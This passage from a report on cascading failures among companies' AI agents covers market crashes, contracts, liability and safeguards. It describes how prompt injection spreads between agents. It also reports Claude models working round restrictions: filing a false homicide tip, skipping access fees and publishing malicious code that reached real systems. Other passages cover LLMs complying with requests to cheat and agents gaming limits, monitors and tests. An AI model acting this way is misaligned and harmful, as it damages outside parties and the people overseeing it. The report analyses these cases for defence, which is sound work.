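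Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer a different explanation. Normally, traders who buy in one market and sell in another keep prices similar across markets, which lets a large seller in one market draw on buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence that this link broke down, so the seller could rely only on buyers in its own market.

These accounts can all be partly true, because a market short of buyers, a program that ignored prices, fast traders reacting to one another and a break in the links between markets could each have made the others worse. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. An agent that observes results and replans might have stopped selling when the price collapsed, or it might have joined the rush to sell, and the crash doesn't show which is more likely.

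### Instructions planted by an outsider

Sarao's alleged orders were misuse by another market participant. An attacker who has no dealings with a company can also misuse its agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model treats the text as a command rather than as information. The attacker needs no password, because the agent is already authorised to send messages or place orders.

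The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains why the danger is greater when agents talk to each other. One agent's output is another's input, so a planted instruction that makes the agent repeat it can spread without further help from the attacker. In the spreading model, the expected total number of affected agents becomes unlimited once the probability of an agent passing the instruction to each contact reaches one divided by the number of contacts. That threshold is one in four for an agent with four trading partners, and one in 1,000 on a public forum where 1,000 agents read each post.

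Researchers have looked for such attacks on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injection attacks in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 72 hours at the end of that month, roughly one for every 45 posts and comments. Some aimed to make agents vote for posts or follow accounts. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many agents obeyed or passed anything on.

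People directed at least some of the manipulation. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler says the most manipulative agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". These agents did what their operators wanted, and the misuse lay in what they tried to make other people's agents do.

Attacks that persuade agents may be more common than attacks that plant commands. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents on Moltbook. Social engineering made up 31.9 per cent of the attacks it identified, and prompt injection made up 3.7 per cent. Hostile posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones. However, the agents' reciprocity rate was only 4.1 per cent, which would probably slow anything that spreads through conversation.

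The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports a harmless experiment in which researchers at the security company Zenity Labs posted links to a website they controlled. More than 1,000 separate agent endpoints visited it within a week. Those agents had read a stranger's post and acted on it, but a cascade requires agents to pass the link on, which the experiment did not test. Moltbook was also largely a place for experiments, and most of its agents probably had less authority and less careful supervision than a company's purchasing agent.

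### A counterparty who knows the objective

A counterparty that knows what an agent pursues or how it reacts can misuse the agent without giving it any instructions, as in the adversarial failures that Manheim describes. Sarao's alleged method depended on other traders and their software treating a large sell order as a sign that prices would fall.

Such exploitation is misuse when the counterparty gets the agent to do something that the agent's organisation, or the law, would not allow. Suppose a supplier knows that a buyer's agent looks only at unit price, so it lowers the price and adds an honestly stated handling fee. The supplier is bargaining hard, because the buyer's company authorised its agent to accept offers like that, however unwisely. The customer who bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 from a vending-machine agent went further, because the agent's operators would never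 have permitted the sale. Many real cases will fall between these two.

This kind of misuse can spread when several companies use agents with the same weakness. A supplier that learns how to get a bad contract past one buyer's agent can try the same offer on every other company whose agent uses the same model. This is closer to agents reacting alike to one signal than to a fault passed along a chain, because the companies don't communicate with each other.

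### Principals who cheat through an agent

An agent's own principal can also misuse it, for example by having it report false figures to a customer or a tax office. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses 13 experiments in four main studies to test whether delegation makes people more willing to do this.

In the first study, 597 people did a task that psychologists often use to measure cheating. Each participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and claiming a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups delegated the reporting to a machine, each instructing it in a different way. In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether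 to use the machine. The results for those who used it were almost the same as in the first study.

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

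Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for instance that the machine should report a two as a six, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid describing the lie and leave the machine to work out how to get the money.

Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness does not fully explain the drop. The vaguer methods did not attract more users. About half of the participants who could choose whether to delegate did so, whichever method they were offered. The result for the dial held when the researchers changed its labels to describe how far to prioritise profit, so it doesn't depend on the word "accuracy" at the other end.

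The third study had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and looked at how the agents responded. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned more by complying.

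When the researchers then added warnings, an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's own instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness. A company can't easily write a ban like that for every way of cheating, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current models. The findings about people should remain valid for longer. The stakes were a few cents, and a manager risks far more than an online participant, but Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts real conduct such as fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

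The objective "cut purchasing cost" is much like the dial. A manager who gives it to an agent may honestly expect the agent to find cheaper suppliers, or may half expect it to mislead suppliers. If the agent then lies to a supplier, the first case is a malfunction and the second is arguably misuse, although the instruction is the same. In the benchmark of constraint violations described earlier, some agents broke rules only when the target was softly worded, so a vague goal may make both the agent and the person who sets it less restrained.

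### Malfunctions that reached other organisations

Some of the clearest recent cases of AI agents harming outside organisations involved no misuse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

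On 18 July, an automated process gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model used its form to submit a false tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

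The list of prohibitions was an incomplete contract of the kind discussed earlier. Whoever wrote it thought of several harmful actions but missed one that a person would probably have recognised as wrong without a rule. Sending the tip was a malfunction because Anthropic did not want it sent and nobody had tricked the model into it.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it.

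Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). When an agent deals with another organisation, that organisation has often set the restriction. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) describes a model that queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee for queries. A purchasing agent that treated a supplier's access rules the same way could put its company in breach of contract while reporting success.

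These cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate, more extreme test, under conditions very different from those of an ordinary purchasing agent. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

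The closest of these incidents to a true cascade happened in another cybersecurity test, where a mistake about a network connection led to a breach at another organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A model published a malicious software package online. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically ran the package to check it, and the model used credentials obtained from this to enter further systems.

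### Why separate logs hide a chain

Anthropic had a transcript of the model writing the police tip, and the website had the submission. But the police found their copy only after Anthropic told them to look, because on its own it resembled any other spam. Each organisation's log records what it received and sent, and a false statement from another company's agent usually looks like an ordinary message.

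Searching a single organisation's logs is hard, even when it owns every record and knows what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts from tests that had internet access. It also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to review.

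A company at the end of a chain has none of these advantages. Suppose a false stock figure passes through five companies, and the last wants to trace it. It can see only the message from the fourth, which must check its own records to identify the third, and so on. If each of the four earlier companies has kept the right records and agrees to share them with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of reaching the source is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Companies that fear blame may be less willing to share. They may also have legitimate reasons to refuse, such as a duty to protect other customers' prices.

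Records of messages are less useful for the other two routes. If 20 agents misread the same notice, no message links them, and each company will find what seems to be an isolated mistake. In a market, the cause may be a combination of thousands of trades, none of which is wrong by itself. The regulators who studied the Flash Crash could obtain trading records from across the market, but they still took almost five months to publish an explanation, which others then disputed. Most trade between companies has no authority that can collect everyone's records, though shared logs could partly make up for this.

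### How much is documented

Each part of a cascade between companies' AI agents has occurred somewhere. The Flash Crash shows that automated trading can spread losses through a real market, but the trading programs did not plan. Moltbook shows that large numbers of agents will act on strangers' posts, but not that they spread harmful instructions from one company to the next. Anthropic's incidents involved planning agents and real outside organisations, but began in tests and internal use. Anthropic found that each of its four cybersecurity incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents.

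In none of these cases did a fault pass from one company's planning agent to a second company's and then to a third's in ordinary business. The prediction that such chains will happen is inferred from their separate parts and supported by the simulated supply chains. Reid and colleagues build a framework around failures that no single organisation's controls can address, but they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how multi-agent systems fail.

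The lack of a documented chain is only weak evidence that there have been none. Companies have only recently begun to connect their agents, so there have been few opportunities for a chain to occur, and many that did occur would go undetected because companies keep separate logs. If investigators had a one in ten chance of detecting and publicising each chain, the chance that none had become public would be about 35 per cent after ten chains and about 4 per cent after 30.

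## Preventing and correcting failures across organisations

Companies can protect themselves against cascading failures before anyone has documented one. They can take some measures alone, but others require their trading partners' agreement or a law. Nearly all the measures rely on something that software or a person can check, such as a spending limit or a completed form, so an agent can sometimes pass the check without serving its purpose.

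### Searching less hard for the best plan

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan will also pick out the worst errors in the scores. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a milder rule called quantilisation. The company starts with a base distribution, which states how likely each plan would be under a trusted practice, such as its human buyers' habits. The agent ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random:

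probability of a plan = base probability ÷ *q* if it is in the top fraction, and 0 if it isn't.

The agent is at most 1/*q* times as likely as human buyers to choose any given plan. If human buyers would choose a ruinous plan once in 10,000 orders, an agent with *q* = 0.1 will choose it at most once in 1,000.

In the earlier model where one plan in 500 had a gross error, an agent that took the best of 1,000 plans had an 86 per cent chance of choosing such a plan, for an average true value of about 0.6. Quantilisation gives these results with the same kind of plans:

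| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of choosing a plan with a gross error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.2% | 100% | 0.0 |

A company has to guess how common gross errors are to choose *q* well, and it gives up some good plans for safety. The protection also weakens if the agent applies the rule to each order separately. With *q* = 0.1, a harm that takes three unusual orders in a row can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The guarantee has been proved mathematically, but none of the experiments described so far tested it on purchasing agents.

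Manheim's objection that weaker optimisation doesn't stop an exploiter applies here, because an exploiter can change the set of plans the agent chooses from. Suppose a buyer's agent receives 90 offers and picks at random from the top tenth. If a supplier submits ten more nearly identical offers with low prices and high fees, these fill the top tenth of the 100 offers, so the agent always picks one of them.

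Manheim adds that such limits don't prevent system-wide failures either. At the shared depot, for example, each retailer's agent could send one to four truckloads a day, and the yard jammed when the total exceeded ten. If each agent picks at random from the top half of its options, it sends three or four. The yard still jams on half of all days with three retailers and every day with four, because each agent optimises less but none takes account of the total.

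Manheim also doubts that formal safety guarantees will cover such cases. Researchers have produced a guarantee for self-driving cars because they understand the physics of collisions almost perfectly, but they understand markets much less well.

### Spending limits and human approval

A spending limit reduces losses regardless of why an agent overspends, and works best when built into the payment system, where the agent can't ignore it. In the simulated supply chains, a cap substantially reduced costs, but the researchers knew future demand when they set it.

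An agent can obey a spending limit and still defeat its purpose. If the limit is £5,000 an order, the agent can buy £20,000 of goods in five orders of £4,000. A limit on the monthly total would prevent this but block more justified purchases. Authority can also change during a task, as it did when the buyer of server hardware lowered its limit too late. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again before each important action. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions needed for it.

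People who review binding commitments before approving them can catch mistakes that numerical limits would miss, such as a sensible-looking order from an unsuitable supplier. The main drawback is the time this takes. If a company's agents propose 400 commitments a day and a proper check takes six minutes, checking them all takes 40 hours. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each. Reviewing only the 40 largest or least reversible commitments would take four hours.

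Tired reviewers may approve almost everything, and agents may learn which summaries win approval. The number of approvals is then weak evidence of safety. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known bad cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions. Without that power, a reviewer can become what Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for outcomes they couldn't control.

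Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge purchases if agents do all the routine buying. Both groups therefore suggest leaving some ordinary decisions to people, even if this is somewhat less efficient.

### Contracts that align companies

Limits and approvals restrain a company's own agent but leave the other company's incentives unchanged. A contract can change those incentives. In 2005, the supply chain researchers Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere analysed one such contract, revenue sharing.

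Suppose a product costs a supplier £20 to make and sells in shops for £100. Customers are equally likely to want any number of units from 0 to 100, and unsold units are worthless. If the supplier charges £60 a unit, the retailer should add units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 60 per cent, which happens at 40 units. But a unit costs the two companies together only £20, so their best order is 80 units.

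Under revenue sharing, the retailer might pay £8 a unit and keep 40 per cent of the revenue, or £40 for each unit sold. It now adds units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 20 per cent (£8 divided by £40), so it orders 80.

| Average result | £60 wholesale price | Revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Units ordered | 40 | 80 |
| Units sold | 32 | 48 |
| Retailer's profit | £800 | £1,280 |
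| Supplier's profit | £1,600 | £1,920 |
| Combined profit | £2,400 | £3,200 |

The retailer pays 40 per cent of the production cost and gets 40 per cent of the revenue, so its profit is always 40 per cent of the combined profit. The order that earns the most combined profit therefore also earns the most for the retailer.

Cachon and Lariviere give the real example of Blockbuster, a video chain whose suppliers cut the price of a tape from $65 to $8 in return for a share of rental income. Julie Mortimer estimated in 2008 that revenue sharing raised the combined profits of studios and rental shops by about 10 per cent on popular titles.

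Revenue sharing aligns the companies with each other but not each agent with its company. A retailer's agent that still pursues low unit cost might order far too much at the low price of £8. The retailer can also keep £288 that it owes the supplier by leaving a tenth of its average revenue unreported, so the supplier has to pay for audits or access to sales records.

### Formal contracts between learning agents

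Agents can also agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. In the earlier forecast game, each company gained £1 by withholding its forecast, so both withheld. Suppose their agents sign a contract under which an agent that withholds pays the other £2. Sharing now brings £1 more than withholding, whatever the other agent does (£99 rather than £98 if the other shares, and £2 rather than £1 if it withholds). Both agents therefore share, and neither has to pay the £2.

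Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied such contracts between learning agents in *Get It in Writing* (2022). They proved that when agents can see the full state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of binding contracts, every equilibrium in which no agent would deviate at any stage maximises total reward. A richer set of contracts raises total welfare even when agents can't see everything. The researchers also simulated traffic, pollution and a shared resource. The agents struggled to explore the possible contracts, so the researchers developed a training method to help them.

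The software in these games enforced every contract, whereas a company may have to sue to enforce one. A contract's effectiveness also depends on what it measures. For example, an agent could meet a duty to share a forecast by reporting that demand will be between 0 and 10,000 units. Safe Pareto improvements, described earlier, instead reduce the damage from conflict, but they need instructions that each side can verify.

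### Shared vocabularies and joint testing

Even honest agents can misunderstand each other. One company's agent may use "delivery" to mean arrival at the warehouse, while another's uses it to mean handing the goods to a haulier. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define such terms in their agreement and have agents exchange standard forms instead of free text.

In their example, a contractor on a short-term job asks the company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes on the request in free text, without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would see that the airport and cabin class were missing and ask for them. The form can't help if the assistant fills the gaps with guesses, which is likely if the company judges it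 by how many forms it completes. Companies also have to negotiate the definitions and keep them up to date.

Companies can use joint testing to find failures that appear only when agents interact. They put their agents into a shared copy of the trading environment, let them deal with one another for many rounds, and introduce faults such as late replies or contradictory data. A company that can't arrange this can build imitation counterparties, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real ones are designed. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so companies must repeat joint tests, which makes them expensive. The tests may also reveal trade secrets.

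Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that someone is monitoring it and in others that nobody is, with everything else the same, to find out whether it behaves better when it recognises a test. If it behaves differently, that would suggest that good test results don't carry over to real trade.

### Verifiable identity and signed logs

A company has to recognise a dishonest counterparty before it can avoid it. Verifiable identity links each agent to a responsible person or organisation through credentials that others can check. Without this link, a supplier with a bad record can return under a new name, or create many agents that recommend one another. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 human principals, an average of roughly 88 each.

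Identifying agents makes it possible to give them reputation scores, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent completes 99 per cent of easy jobs and 70 per cent of hard ones. Its success rate is 84.5 per cent if half its jobs are hard, but rises to 96.1 per cent if only a tenth are, without any gain in skill. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for particular skills, which make it harder for an agent to win trust in one field by doing easy work in another. However, the open internet has no widely trusted body to issue agents' credentials.

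Signed logs help trace a fault through several companies. Each company cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions, so anyone can detect later changes. A company that signed a message listing 5,000 cartons can't later claim that it listed 500, though the signature doesn't show that the cartons existed.

Companies may refuse to show competitors their complete logs, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that each company check its own subcontractor and pass a signed summary up the chain. In some cases, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. But a signed quality score is also a proxy, and a company may choose its checks to raise the score. Similarly, if a monitor reads agents' reasoning logs and developers use its verdicts for training, the agents may learn to hide bad plans instead of dropping them. Reid and colleagues therefore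 advise keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training.

### Cancellation periods and circuit breakers

A cancellation period gives people time to reverse a deal before it becomes final. It would have helped the server buyer, whose agent exceeded the new limit by accident. However, it also causes delay and leaves the other side uncertain.

An agent can also speculate during the period before a deal becomes final. Suppose the market price is equally likely to rise or fall by £1,000 in that time. A buyer that cancels after every fall and buys again at the lower price gains £500 on average at the seller's expense. An agent might also order from five suppliers and cancel four, which would make demand look five times as high as it is. A cancellation fee discourages both tactics but also penalises honest mistakes.

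Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when a measure of the whole system, such as total use of a shared resource, passes a threshold. They address feedback loops that no participant can stop alone. During the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event isn't enough to determine how much of the recovery it caused.

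A visible threshold can change behaviour before anyone reaches it. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders had a reason to sell before a closure trapped them. The markets closed twice in four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. Reid and colleagues want to hide the triggers so that agents can't game them. But secrecy makes planning harder for honest companies, and agents that trade every day may still infer the threshold. A marketplace can also pause only its own trading, so stopping a cascade across several marketplaces requires an agreement among their operators.

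### The 2026 delegation framework

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these measures into a framework for delegating tasks. It has five requirements: continuous assessment of agents, the ability to reassign work, transparent records, markets that can match tasks to agents at scale, and resilience to failures across the system.

Its central rule is to delegate only work whose result someone can verify. If a task is too vague to verify, the delegating agent divides it until each part has a suitable check. A company might replace "find a reliable supplier" with checks of insurance, past deliveries and product samples. These checks make it harder for a supplier's agent to falsely claim success. But they turn a broad goal into a set of proxies and leave out whatever nobody knows how to verify, such as whether the supplier will be helpful in a crisis.

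The framework uses deposits to discourage bad work. The party doing the task puts money into escrow, and the client can challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. Suppose a supplier saves £200 by doing a job badly, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the client notices and wins. The deposit must then exceed £800 to make cheating unprofitable. A small client may be unable to afford a matching bond, and so may never challenge bad work.

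Long delegation chains also have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. In practice, someone with money must guarantee the agent's promise.

All this checking takes time and computation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that small, routine tasks may not justify it, and that competition will push agents to skip it. They propose compulsory checks for some kinds of work, including financial transactions. Their paper proposes a framework and includes no experiment. *AESP* (2026), which describes a payment protocol for agents, shows how software might implement parts of the framework.

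### Commitments that no person chose

When prevention fails, courts may have to decide whether a company must honour what its agent agreed. A human agent can bind a company by acting within their authority, and sometimes merely by appearing to have it. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the law generally treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. For example, the US E-SIGN Act of 2000 upholds contracts formed by software if the software's actions are legally attributable to the party being bound.

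In its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, offers countries a fuller set of rules. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide whose action it was. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
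- Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.
- Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from breaking the law.

The server buyer would probably have to honour its deal under these rules, because it had granted the original $20,000 limit itself and the seller had no reason to suspect a change. The vending-machine customer who got $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 must have known that the operator didn't expect such a sale. But the operator would also have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the sale, which is harder if its agents had already given discounts against instructions.

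Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, found no knowledge of a mistake that would undo the contracts, and held the platform in breach for cancelling the trades. Those programs followed fixed rules, but someone who writes a prompt for a planning agent may never have thought about the price. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and use, but left the matter to judges.

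Companies can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that the European Law Institute had not yet adopted as of May 2026. Under these terms, each company promises to set its agent's parameters to match the contract. The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the contract's parameters or purposes, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set.

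An agent that orders three months' stock to lower unit cost has followed its user's objective, so the last definition wouldn't release the retailer. The retailer would then bear the cost of the poor proxy it chose, which would give it a reason to choose a better one.

One version of the terms lets a company accept or reject an unexpected outcome after its agent has acted. The company could then accept only the outcomes that benefit it, much as a buyer might speculate during a cancellation period. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner require prompt notice, which limits the time to do this.

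### Prices that no person chose

Competition law has more difficulty with prices set by agents. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as being under the control of the company that uses it, much as an employee is. A company therefore can't avoid liability for an unlawful agreement by saying that software made it. But EU law, like US law, generally allows companies to adapt independently to competitors' prices, so it may not cover tacit collusion between agents.

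Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The ban covers methods that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. California also forbids coercing another company into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. Two companies whose separate agents learned not to undercut each other might fall outside both rules.

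### Whether liability will correct agents

Supporters of liability argue that companies will choose better objectives and safeguards if they have to pay for the harm their agents cause. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI systems lack intentions, so the law should judge their conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. An injured company then wouldn't have to prove what an agent or its principal intended. Contracts can extend this incentive along a chain of suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a client recovering its loss from its direct supplier, which then claims against its own subcontractor.

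The opposing argument is that this pressure does not apply to harm spread over many organisations. Suppose a fault costs 200 companies £500 each, £100,000 in total, and bringing a claim costs £2,000. No company has a reason to sue alone. Even if they sued together, they would have to find the source. In the earlier example with five companies, an investigator had a 41 per cent chance of tracing a fault to its origin. At those odds, the company responsible would expect to pay only £41,000, and would have no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent £100,000 of harm.

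Some failures also have no single cause. Reid and colleagues point out that many individually reasonable actions can add up to harm with no decisive contributor. At the depot, if three retailers each send four truckloads, the yard jams, and removing any one retailer would prevent the jam. If four retailers each send four, removing one still leaves 12 truckloads and a jam, so each can truthfully say that the yard would have jammed without its trucks. Courts sometimes relax the usual test of causation in such cases, but a retailer that couldn't see the total may still not have been careless.

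Gaps in the law make claims even harder. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract. An EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault. But it compensates individuals for injury and certain damage to property or data, and doesn't cover a company's lost profits.

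Liability can also lead companies to take the wrong precautions. A company that fears a lawsuit may keep fewer logs, or have an employee approve hundreds of orders a day so that it can claim human oversight. Courts could discourage such token oversight by asking whether it caught errors.

The two sides' arguments fit different failures. Liability should work well when one company's agent makes a false promise to a known customer who loses enough to sue. It is much weaker against accidental steering, where lawmakers could instead place the duty on whoever controls the shared system. The haulier, for example, can count every truckload and turn some away, so nobody would need to prove which retailer caused the jam. Agents that meet on the open internet often have no such operator between them. Reid and colleagues conclude that some remaining gaps cannot be closed by any single company or voluntary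 group, and leave lawmakers to decide whether to intervene.
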